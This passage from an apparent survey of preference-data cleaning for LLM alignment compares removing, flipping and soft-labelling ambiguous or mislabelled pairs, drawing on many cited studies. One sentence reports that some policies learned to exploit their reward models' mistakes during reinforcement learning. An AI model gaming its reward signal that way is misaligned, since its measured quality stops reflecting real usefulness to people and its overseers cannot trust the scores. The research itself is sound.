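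The row without the variance test should isolate the effect of disagreement, which appears to lower the score by 0.3 points. But removing the test more than doubled the number of accepted responses, from 1,871 to about 4,300. That is odd, because three scores that are all at least 7, or all at most 4, can fail the test only if the highest and lowest are nearly three points apart, as with 7, 7 and 10. Removing the flaw-finding model is just as puzzling, because it added only 172 responses but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.50 to 7.24. By contrast, replacing Qwen with a different evaluator changed over a quarter of the selected responses and lowered the score by at most 0.05. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 0.3-point drop is weak evidence about disagreement.

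### Rules that dataset makers use

Dataset makers usually filter before any training, with simpler rules. For the original HelpSteer2 ratings, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) added two raters when the first three differed by more than 2 points on a response's helpfulness. They then removed a pair if even the three closest ratings of either response were more than 2 points apart, much as they later did for direct comparisons. This removed about 10% of the data. They chose 2 points as a compromise between reducing noise and keeping data, recognizing that some differences reflect taste rather than misunderstanding. Across all stages of quality control, they discarded about half of the ratings they collected.

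A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 73.9% for the same model trained on the much larger HH-RLHF. The two datasets differ in their prompts, responses, annotators and type of label, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to filtering.

The HelpSteer2 rule removes responses that people disagree about and keeps near-ties. Rules based on a score gap do the reverse. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a rule that requires a gap of at least 2 points for helpfulness data but accepts a gap of 1 for safety data if the better response scores above 3. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), which presents a reward model for images and text, reports discarding pairs judged equal in quality. When the scores differed very little, the developers had GPT-4o write a new chosen response to make the preference clearer.

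Model-based filters also discard good data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on another reward model, acknowledges that some of the discarded pairs were neither wrong nor useless, because the filtering models have their own biases.

Dataset makers seldom test their filtering rules against unfiltered data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) comes close by comparing five minimum gaps between the rubric scores of the two responses in a pair. Raising the minimum from 1 point to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-adjusted win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The best result came at 3 points, so filtering more strictly than 1 point gained almost nothing. Every run had a minimum gap, so the experiment can't show what removing pairs with gaps below 1 point achieved.

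### Ambiguous, mislabelled or too difficult?

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, computed implicit margins with a model that had already been through preference training, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, and trained other models on them. This is almost the same as keeping only the high-loss pairs. The resulting models beat models trained on the full dataset in more than two thirds of the comparisons, which covered four datasets including UltraFeedback. If high-loss pairs were mostly ambiguous or wrong, training on only these pairs should have failed badly.

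Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with small margins produce the largest gradients and so teach the most. But a mislabelled pair produces an even larger gradient, and their ranking puts negative margins first. Their justification assumes well-labelled data, in which negative margins shouldn't occur. Their result and Selective DPO's seem unlikely to both hold in general. One difference is that Qi and colleagues measure difficulty with a separate model, while Gao, Li and colleagues use copies of the model they are about to train, so a pair that is borderline for one model may not be for the other.

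Other developers exclude both the easiest and the hardest pairs. For the reinforcement learning stage of a reward model that writes out its judgements, *RightDiff* (2026) had an earlier version of the model judge each pair eight times, then drew 5,000 pairs from those it got right two to six times. This deliberately keeps pairs the model is unsure about, while leaving out those it has already mastered and those it almost always gets "wrong", which are the most likely to have bad labels.

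Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, also found the middle most useful. They estimated each pair's influence, meaning how much a training step on it would lower the loss on a separate validation set. They then divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on test pairs and pushed the average margin below zero. The highest third led to overfitting, and the middle third worked best. They describe the lowest third as probably noisy or ambiguous, but they infer this from the training results, not from people's judgements. They also found that the same pair can help one model and harm another.

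Influence is slow to compute, so they approximate it partly with a difference between two losses: the current model's loss on a pair, minus the loss of a second model trained on the validation set. This can separate some pairs that an ordinary loss filter confuses. On a near-tie, both models should have a loss of about 0.69, so the difference is about zero. On a difficult pair that the second model has learned to rank correctly, the current model's loss might be 0.69 and the second model's 0.31, a difference of 0.38. On a mislabelled pair, the second model may give the label an even lower probability than the current model does, which makes the difference negative.

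The researchers kept 50% to 64% of the data with a filter that combines this difference with the implicit margin, and training on that subset improved the average win rate by 13.58% over training on all the data. However, a pair that is too difficult for both models still looks like a near-tie, and a pair that annotators split on looks mislabeled if its label records the minority's choice.

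## Why remove such pairs instead of relabelling them?

Flipping a label (swapping the chosen and rejected responses) helps only if the opposite label is right. An ambiguous pair has no right label, so flipping replaces one arbitrary winner with another. This is the main argument for removal. In the broadest comparison of cleaning methods, removal usually beat flipping. But filters never flag only ambiguous pairs, and flipping can do better when most of the flagged labels are plainly wrong.

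### A mixed group of flagged pairs

In an invented example, a filter flags 100 pairs as unreliable. Of these, 40 are mislabelled, 40 are nearly tied, and 20 are correctly labelled but were flagged by mistake.

| Treatment | Right labels | Wrong labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all 100 alone | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Flip all 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Remove all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flipping the labels corrects 40 of them, makes 20 correct ones wrong, and doesn't help with the near-ties. Removing the pairs eliminates all the wrong and arbitrary labels but also loses 20 correct ones.

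Flipping looks better on a simple count, because it leaves 20 more right labels than wrong ones. If we ignore the near-ties, removal is better only if a wrong label does more than twice as much damage as a right label does good. That is plausible, since late in training a mislabelled pair can have twenty times the weight of a clear pair that the model has already learned. The mix also matters, because with 30 mislabelled pairs and 30 correct ones, flipping would leave as many wrong labels as before.

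Filtering near-ties can also do harm, because a filter whose models slightly favour length will tend to flag the pairs where the shorter response won. Suppose the labels of 80 near-ties are evenly split between longer and shorter responses, and the filter flags all 40 that favour the shorter one. Removing those 40 leaves 40 labels, all for the longer response, and flipping them leaves 80 such labels. Both teach a preference for length, but the effect of flipping is initially twice as strong. For these pairs, removal is better than flipping but worse than leaving the labels unchanged.

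Removal is the obvious choice when a developer knows that a pair is tied. *TOUMAII* (2026) describes a dataset of 4.5 million pairs for training models to call software tools. In most of the pairs its developers removed, the rejected response scored the same as the reference answer on every part of the scoring system. They also removed pairs with long free-text values in the chosen response, because they couldn't reliably check whether two such values meant the same thing.

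### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared removal and flipping on a larger scale. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers 13 cleaning methods. Ten of these are five ways of flagging pairs, each with a version that removes them and a version that flips them:

- GPT-4o gives the rejected response a higher score.
- The pair has one of the lowest average margins from eight models trained on the same dataset.
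- All six members of a committee of outside reward models prefer the rejected response.
- At least four of the six prefer it.
- The pair has one of the lowest gaps in "instruction-following difficulty", which measures how little the prompt helps a language model predict a response.

The other three methods only remove data. Two keep about 6,000 prompts selected for complexity or variety, and the third drops pairs based on the difficulty score of the chosen response.

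The datasets were HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 73,000 training pairs built around harmful prompts. For each version of each dataset, Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the chosen responses and then ran DPO on the pairs. A reward model that played no part in the cleaning scored the resulting policy's answers. These are the average rewards for the majority vote:

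| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 7.287 | 7.010 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.253 | 4.028 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 8.478 | 3.179 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 6.834 | 5.458 |

Removing the flagged pairs beat both flipping their labels and no cleaning on all four datasets. Flipping beat no cleaning only on HH-RLHF. Across all five ways of flagging pairs, removal got a higher reward than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons. Removal beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, while flipping did so in only 3.

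Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers to 200 prompts with those of the policy trained on uncleaned data. They report wins and ties together, which makes the results hard to interpret, because two equally good policies would score above 50% whenever some comparisons end in ties. On UltraFeedback, removal by average margin had a win-or-tie rate of 68%, but its average reward fell from 4.109 to 3.889.

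The largest gap in the table, on PKU-SafeRLHF, is probably not a fair measure of the harm from flipping. Removing only the pairs that all six reward models voted against cut the reward to 3.273, almost as low as flipping did. The majority vote removes all of those pairs and others, yet removing this larger group raised the reward to 8.478. The pattern was the same when two other reward models scored the answers, so the cause seems to lie in the training. Yeh and Li don't report repeated training runs for these comparisons, and scoring the same policies with more reward models can't show how much the results would change in a second run.

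They also tested majority-vote removal, but not flipping, with seven other training algorithms and four other language models. With the other algorithms, removal beat no cleaning in 26 of 28 cases. Across the five language models, including Llama-3-8B, removal raised the reward in all 10 cases on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only 5 of 10 on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many provocative prompts, which are more likely to get two bad responses, so removal may help most with pairs where both responses are bad.

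### What did the majority vote remove?

To explain why removing pairs worked better than flipping their labels, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs usually had clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for a list of product descriptions with no product data, and the responses were usually generic or made up. Flipping the label can't fix such a pair, and it damaged other pairs whose labels were already correct. Yeh and Li give no counts, so the shares of mislabelled, ambiguous and correct pairs in the flagged group are unknown.

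This explanation fits the argument for removal, but it also suggests that some of the benefit had little to do with preferences. The chosen responses served as examples during fine-tuning, so removing a pair with a bad prompt also removed a bad example, while flipping the pair replaced it with the other generic or made-up response. The two methods that select prompts without checking the labels also beat no cleaning on three of the four datasets. On HH-RLHF they scored 6.720 and 6.770, higher than most methods that check labels. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much of the gain comes from simply having less data.

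The majority vote is also a poor detector of ambiguity. It flags a pair when at least four of six reward models contradict the label, so it keeps every pair on which they split 3–3. Yeh and Li compared its choices on HH-RLHF with GPT-4o's and found that the two usually differed on pairs with responses of similar quality. They argue that a single judge has about an even chance of keeping a pair of two harmful responses, while a committee's votes will be mixed, making removal more likely. But if six models each picked at random, at least four would contradict the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge. Their explanation works only if the six models tend to lean together against the label.

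In PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li test what to do with "unreliable" pairs, a group that mixes wrong labels, bad prompts and ambiguous pairs. They don't test the ambiguous pairs separately. HelpSteer2 would make that possible, since 22% of the pairs in its direct comparisons have an average preference of zero. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without verified labels, they can't measure how many unreliable pairs a method misses or how many good ones it flags.

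### How many pairs to remove

For the two methods that need a cut-off, Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs. They conclude that the best share is between 20% and 30%, which they connect to earlier estimates of noise in HH-RLHF. The average rewards give only weak support for this:

| Dataset and method | None removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, average margin | 6.001 | 6.143 | 5.931 | **6.333** | 6.057 |
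| HH-RLHF, difficulty gap | 6.001 | **6.060** | 5.784 | 5.817 | 5.798 |
| UltraFeedback, average margin | **4.109** | 3.992 | 3.889 | 3.842 | 3.731 |
| UltraFeedback, difficulty gap | 4.109 | **4.165** | 3.719 | 3.708 | 3.992 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, average margin | 6.318 | 5.998 | **6.482** | 5.884 | 5.870 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, difficulty gap | 6.318 | **7.105** | 6.322 | 6.929 | 6.719 |
| HelpSteer2, average margin | 6.509 | 5.657 | 6.534 | 6.401 | **6.544** |
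| HelpSteer2, difficulty gap | 6.509 | 5.814 | 6.561 | **6.750** | 6.705 |

The highest reward falls at 20% or 30% in only three of the eight rows. On UltraFeedback, each increase in the share of pairs removed by average margin lowered the reward. The win-or-tie rates fit the conclusion better, with five of eight peaks at 20% or 30%. But the jumps between neighbouring columns look too erratic for a real optimum. On HelpSteer2, for example, both methods did much worse at 10% than at 0% or 20%.

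### Where flipping did better

The clearest exception in PrefCleanBench is the unanimous vote on HH-RLHF. Flipping the pairs on which all six reward models contradicted the label gave a reward of 6.842, compared with 6.278 for removing them. Flipping also scored higher on the two other reward models used to score the answers. This is what we would expect from the argument, because unanimous contradiction is the best sign in the benchmark that a label is wrong.

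On UltraFeedback, flipping pairs with low average margins also gave a higher reward than removing them, 4.114 compared with 3.889. The reward with no cleaning was 4.109, so removal lowered it here and flipping barely changed it.

Yeh and colleagues had earlier run a similar comparison on HH-RLHF alone, with the same language model and the same reward model as the main judge. Their policy trained on uncleaned data scored 5.30.

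| Pairs flagged | Removed | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None of eight outside reward models agrees with the label | 5.49 | 6.00 |
| At most three of the eight agree | 7.14 | 7.40 |
| One outside reward model disagrees | 7.22 | 6.96 |
| GPT-4o disagrees | 6.53 | 5.86 |
| Lowest 10% by average margin of models trained on HH-RLHF | 5.80 | 5.41 |

Flipping won for both committee votes, and removal won for the other three. The first row matches the unanimous vote in PrefCleanBench, so two experiments favour flipping for such pairs. The second row is harder to reconcile with the argument for removal. The researchers' analysis suggests that many pairs with partial support are matters of taste or have two bad responses, yet flipping them all gave the highest score in the study. The researchers' own method, which flips, keeps or removes pairs according to their likely cause, scored lower, at 7.32, but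 had the highest win-or-tie rate, 77%, when GPT-4o compared answers to 100 prompts.

Small differences between these numbers mean little. The two studies trained the same model on uncleaned HH-RLHF, with slightly different settings, and got rewards of 5.30 and 6.00. That 0.7 gap is larger than the difference between removal and flipping in most rows of the table.

The strongest case for flipping comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose developers collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation. They then tried "recycling" the discarded pairs by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. A reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks when trained on the 26 million pairs. Adding flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million raised the average to 88.6% and improved the score on every benchmark.

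An earlier experiment with 16 million pairs makes it unlikely that more data alone explains this. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting reward model, but adding curated pairs did, and including the flipped pairs helped further at every stage.

The way the developers selected these pairs probably explains the difference from PrefCleanBench. In the earlier experiment, people or language models had judged the rejected response to be better in each flipped pair. In the automated stage of curation, the developers took pairs whose labels contradicted their best reward model and checked them with several language models, also giving those models similar examples labelled by people. Each flip therefore had some evidence for the new label beyond a low margin. But the developers don't separate mislabelled pairs from near-ties, so although the flipped pairs were useful as a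 group, the gain doesn't show that flipping the ambiguous ones helped.

### Flipping and smoothing in HH-RLHF

Wang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF by the average margin of ten reward models and relabelled suspect pairs instead of deleting them. They flipped every label in the two lowest tenths of the dataset and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Validation accuracy had been below chance before the flip and was much higher after it. They conclude that even wrongly labelled pairs contain useful preference information.

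Flipping the labels was almost guaranteed to improve accuracy, because scores that fit one set of labels fit the flipped labels equally well once their signs are reversed. A reward model that was right 40% of the time should therefore be right about 60% of the time after flipping. But flipping can't fix the ambiguous pairs in the next two tenths, where accuracy was about 50% and would stay there if every score were reversed.

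This experiment also doesn't show that flipping is better than removal, because it has no version with the pairs removed. Yeh and colleagues ranked the pairs using eight models of their own and tested both treatments on the lowest tenth. Removal raised the policy's reward by 0.50, while flipping raised it by only 0.11 (see the table above).

Label smoothing is a milder kind of relabelling. It gives every pair the same soft label, a probability of 1 − α for the recorded winner. The developer sets α without regard to how annotators voted. With α at 0.1, training widens the margin only to about 2.2, where the predicted probability is 90%. For a near-tie that starts at a margin of zero, smoothing reduces the size of the initial gradient on the margin from 0.5 to 0.4. The label still favours an arbitrary winner, but the model can't become extremely confident about it.

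In their introduction, Wang and colleagues propose smoothing the labels of ambiguous pairs. On the full dataset, however, they tested smoothing on pairs with negative average margins, which are more likely to be mislabelled. They combined this with an "adaptive margin", which changes the loss to require a wider gap in scores for pairs with stronger preferences. They also tested flipping labels, with and without the adaptive margin. During reinforcement learning, policies trained with any of these three reward models drifted steadily from their starting point, while the policy trained with the ordinary reward model moved in sudden jumps. GPT-4 also judged the three policies better than the ordinary one, by more on harmful prompts than on helpful ones. Part of the gain on harmful prompts may come from the adaptive margin, since using it without relabelling also improved results there.

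When researchers trained a model only on an ambiguous tenth of the data, label smoothing had almost no effect. It helped more on the tenth with the clearest preferences, where it stopped the training loss from falling quickly to zero. But they judged smoothing on ambiguous pairs by whether it helped the model tell similar responses apart. If the responses are equally good, the model should instead give them nearly equal scores, so this test could miss a benefit.

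### Deleting a tie or recording it as one

A tie has a correct soft label, which is 50%. *RENEW* (2026) compares deleting ties with giving them this label, though for models that predict what happens in simulated puzzles, not for language models. Two predicted sequences tie when they have exactly the same error, so ties can be identified with certainty. The researchers tested two training methods on three puzzles, with five random seeds each. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, including ties with the 50% label reduced the ordinary method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the researchers' own method from 0.078 to 0.085. On the other two puzzles, including ties changed the error by less than 10%, and most differences were within the margin of error. It may therefore matter little whether developers delete exact ties or label them correctly.

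The difficult part is knowing which preference pairs are tied. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) proposes a version of DPO that divides each pair's training signal between reinforcing the label, reversing it, and pushing the margin towards zero. The split depends on how the pair's implicit margin compares with a running average. The researchers object to filtering because a pair with a reversed label is still useful once the reversal is detected.

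They trained a small Qwen model with and without each action and measured its average win rate against ordinary DPO on four tests:

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| All three actions | 59.0% |
| Without the tie action | 57.6% |
| Without reversal | 51.6% |
| Less weight on uncertain pairs, no correction | 53.4% |

Reversing labels accounts for much more of the gain than neutralizing ties. The 1.4-point gain from neutralizing ties could be chance, especially since the researchers picked the four tests with the clearest trends. None of the versions simply deletes the suspect pairs.

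The method also often fails to identify ties. When Cho and colleagues gave it pairs with equal quality scores, it put an average weight of 71% on reinforcing the label, 19% on reversing it and only 9% on the tie action. One likely reason is the running average. Once most pairs have positive margins, a tie's margin of zero is below average, so the tie starts to look like a reversed label.

### Choosing between them

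Flipping the label makes sense for mislabelled pairs when there is good evidence for the opposite label, such as a unanimous committee or a second human judgement. A low margin from models trained on the same data is weaker evidence, so removing the pair is safer. Removal also makes sense for pairs with two bad responses or a meaningless prompt, because no label makes them good examples. For near-ties, removal is better than flipping, but a 50% label should work about as well as removal if the developer can identify the near-ties. Label smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't correct wrong labels, so it is most useful when a label is probably right.

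None of these treatments works well for split pairs. Flipping a minority label records the majority's choice as if everyone shared it, and removing the pair deletes the disagreement. The individual votes are a better guide to what a model should learn from such a pair.

Most filters flag a mixture, so a developer could have people judge a random sample of the flagged pairs, with an option to call a tie, before deciding what to do with the rest. A hundred judgements would be enough to distinguish a group with 80% wrong labels, where flipping makes sense, from one like the invented example, where only 40% are wrong. In the second case, the choice depends on how much damage would come from the 20 correct labels that flipping would make wrong.

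## What is lost by removing them, and how else can they be used?

Near-tied pairs provide little information about which response is better, so little is lost by deleting them. Deleting pairs on which annotators split is a greater loss, because it removes evidence that people want different things and can make the majority's preference look almost universal. Researchers have proposed several ways to train on ambiguous pairs instead, but few have compared them with plain deletion, and most of these methods need several votes on each pair.

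### How removal favors the majority

Suppose 70% of people prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer short ones, and a dataset contains many pairs like the necklace one. Four people, drawn at random, vote on each pair. The labels then depend on what the developer does with the votes:

| Rule | Pairs kept | Long answer wins | Margin a reward model would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one vote per pair | 100% | 70% | 0.8 |
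| Use the majority, drop 2–2 pairs | 74% | 89% | 2.1 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 25% | 97% | 3.4 |

Removing pairs that annotators disagree on makes the trained model favor the majority's view more strongly, though a developer might remove them to avoid taking sides. Filtering out high-loss pairs tends to have the same effect, even with one vote per pair, because the filter is more likely to remove minority labels, which fit the model's predictions less well.

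Removing every ambiguous pair wouldn't make the model neutral either. Users will still ask about necklaces, and the length of the model's answers will depend on what it learned from clear pairs, where the longer answer may have won because it was more complete. Similarly, the model will still refuse some borderline requests and answer others, but the dataset will no longer show that annotators disagreed about which to refuse.

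None of this is a reason to keep arbitrary labels on near-ties. When two responses are equally good, the people who picked the less popular one don't hold a minority view that needs protection.

### What reward models learn from divided votes

Keeping pairs that annotators disagree on doesn't preserve the disagreement if the reward model doesn't learn it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings, combined across annotators, and measured how far apart it scored the two responses in held-out pairs. The average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. It was 1.22 on pairs with diverging preferences, and 1.34 on those where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. The model scored responses in the most divided pairs almost as far apart as those in the agreed pairs.

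They also trained Bradley–Terry models on every individual vote, which has the same effect as using soft labels. On MultiPref, this lowered the average probability that the model gave its favored response from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. The model became less confident in general, but its margins were no more useful for distinguishing strongly divided pairs, with an AUROC of 0.438, compared with 0.458 after training on majority labels and 0.5 for guessing.

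Their alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts an average and a spread for each response instead of a single score, so the difference between two responses' scores also has a spread. The model treats a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the averages and spreads so that the predicted share of each category matches its share of the annotators' votes.

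With these categories, the model can distinguish a near-tie from a split. If the average difference is zero and its spread is 1, the model predicts a tie 38% of the time and a significant preference 7% of the time each for A and B. If the spread is 3, ties fall to 13% and significant preferences rise to 31% in each direction. Votes that record only a winner would be 50–50 in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues find divided pairs by taking the gap between the two averages and subtracting a multiple of the two spreads. On MultiPref, this raised the AUROC to 0.615, which is 0.16 higher than the ordinary reward model, with almost the same accuracy at predicting which response people preferred (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts the whole distribution of ratings reached an AUROC of 0.648.

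That is real progress, but a detector that scores 0.615 is still weak. If the measure's values follow bell curves of equal width for divided and other pairs, about 20% of the pairs in the tenth of MultiPref that it ranks as most divisive would be strongly divided, compared with 11% in a random tenth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that once a model has found such pairs, developers could remove them or give them special treatment.

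"Diverging Preferences" recommends removing divisive prompts from benchmarks. An AI judge picked a winner on 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, about as often as on pairs where people agreed (73%). The researchers also used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark graded by an AI judge, and read them. On 21 of these, the tested models differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. A model trained on split pairs to be more cautious, or to ask what the user meant, could lose points on such a benchmark even if many users would be happy with it.

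### Correcting the ratings or silencing people?

Some developers remove unreliable annotators instead of ambiguous pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent answers in both PRISM and PluriHarms, and reported that filtering annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That figure comes only from PluriHarms, which contains harm ratings of single prompts, not preference pairs.

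The filter relies on an inconsistency ratio. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided that variation by the variation they would expect in a random set of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict the person's rating.

Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those above it. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while drawing from only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts. It also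 doesn't compare the result with removing a random half of the annotators, which would change the verdict on some borderline prompts too.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable answers make harm ratings too permissive. If they are right, the filter corrects the data. But the ratio can also penalize careful judgment. Suppose a theme contains two mild prompts and two serious ones. One annotator rates them 80, 80, 85 and 85, and another rates them 10, 20, 80 and 90. The second annotator's ratings vary far more within the theme, though both annotators might repeat their own ratings exactly next week. A filter that removes the second annotator also removes the reasonable view that the mild prompts are fine.

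Their statistical model gives another reason not to remove people on this basis. Differences between annotators account for only about 11% of the variation in the ratio, and differences between themes for about half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency isn't a stable personal trait. They found that age, politics, income and similar characteristics hardly predict it, so the filter probably doesn't exclude a particular demographic group. But people with high ratios tend to be more permissive, so removing them excludes a point of view.

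Direct contradictions are a safer basis for filtering. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a stray cat, and 6 to a much more graphic version. When one of two similar prompts was plainly worse, annotators rated them in the wrong order by more than 15 points in about 8% of comparisons. Deleting such answers is unlikely to remove anyone's considered opinion, and the person's other ratings can stay. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether any of this produces a better reward model.

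### Soft labels and anchors

The simplest way to keep a split pair is to use its vote share as a soft label. Fang and colleagues compared this with majority labels, using reward models with 3 billion parameters. These are the accuracies on RewardBench and a second benchmark, PPE-P:

| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
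| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Average and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Average and spread, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Soft labels gave higher accuracy in three of the four columns and lower accuracy in the first. They more clearly improved how well the predicted probabilities matched the outcomes, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared error of those probabilities. After training on MultiPref, the Brier score on PPE-P was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the model trained on majority labels.

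Predicting a spread improved accuracy little until the researchers added anchors, which are rough grades showing whether a response clears a low and a high bar for quality. The grades in the last row come from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and probably explain much of the gain, because they add information from a strong outside model that the models in the other rows don't receive. A Bradley–Terry model trained with the same grades would be a fairer comparison, but it isn't among the four approaches they tested.

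The spread can itself be used to score responses more cautiously. Suppose response A has an average of 2 and a spread of 2, while B has an average of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5. A has the higher average, but if the score is the average minus the spread, A scores 0 and B scores 1. When Fang and colleagues used cautious scores of this kind to pick the best of several responses, a larger reward model gave the picks higher scores. This method suits a developer who wants answers that few people dislike, but it penalizes an answer that a minority loves, because mixed reactions increase the spread.

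During reinforcement learning, the policies trained with majority labels, or with a spread but no anchors, soon got worse because they learned to exploit their reward models' mistakes. The policy trained with anchors maintained its performance. Fang and colleagues didn't compare any of these methods with removing the divided pairs.

When each pair has only one vote, the soft label needs another source. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compute it in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* by applying the logistic function to the average margin of their ten reward models. The running routine pair gets a label of 50%, and the request for Demi Lovato's address gets 99.99%. The pair about studying for a test gets 0.3%, which in effect reverses its wrong label.

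GPT-4 rated the resulting policy better than ordinary RLHF on 69 of 100 harmful prompts and worse on 7. On 100 prompts about helpfulness, it rated the policy better on 24 and worse on 16, a difference that could easily be chance. Flipping the labels with the lowest margins did almost as well on harmful prompts, with 66 wins and 10 losses, so most of the benefit there probably comes from correcting wrong labels. A soft label from an ensemble also reflects the models' predictions rather than human votes, so if all ten models favor long answers, the necklace pair will get a confident label.

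Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used a language model to supply the missing votes. They sampled ten judgements of each pair from Llama 3 70B and converted them into a number m, which is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split 5–5. The loss becomes −log σ(margin − m), so the reward model has to score the two responses further apart when the sampled votes agree.

This method puts more emphasis on agreed pairs but doesn't make the model less confident on divided ones. For a 5–5 pair, m is 0 and the formula is the ordinary loss for a hard label, so further training still widens the margin. To test the method, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. For prompts with several good answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The gain is small and comes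 from only 106 pairs, and ten samples from one language model may not resemble ten people. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether they do is mixed, and that counting votes doesn't settle how to treat minority views fairly.

### Giving divided pairs less weight

Another approach keeps the hard label but trains less on pairs that annotators disagree about. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, call their version Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It has four steps:

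1. Estimate how often each annotator gives the right answer when the truth is A, B or a tie. The truth is unknown, so the method alternates between inferring it from the votes and re-estimating the annotators.
2. Label each pair with the most probable answer, and delete the pair if that answer is a tie.
3. Measure agreement among the annotators who picked a winner, counting reliable ones more. The result, s, is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
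4. Multiply the pair's DPO loss by ½(tanh(s) + 1).

With four equally reliable annotators, a 4–0 pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–1 pair gets 0.59. An even split would get 0.5, but the second step deletes it. The weight changes only how fast the model learns from a pair. The label is still hard, so the margin keeps growing whatever the vote share.

These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, with versions that leave out parts of the method:

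| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident judgements | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates and tie removal only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Weighting alone had no clear benefit. Most of the gain came from the first two steps, which delete far more pairs than the baseline does. Under a simple vote count, 12% of MultiPref's pairs were ties, compared with 29% under RGPO's estimates. On HelpSteer2 the share rose from 12% to 32%. Both the baseline and RGPO drop their ties before training, so these results support removing ambiguous pairs at least as much as keeping them. RGPO also beat the filter in the second row, which is the closest comparison with plain removal, but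 that filter relied on annotators' stated confidence rather than on whether they disagreed.

RGPO's effect depends on the setting. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding RGPO to DPO lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. Adding it to SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, raised the length-adjusted score from 73.1% to 80.1%.

RGPO also discounts minority views, because it assumes that every pair has one true preference. Someone who always prefers short answers when most annotators want long ones will look unreliable and have less influence on later labels. Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, but disagreeing with it still lowers a person's reliability score. The reliability estimates are also doubtful for HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators. The researchers used each rating's position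 in the list as a stand-in, so one "annotator" may be many people.

### Learning from the chosen response alone

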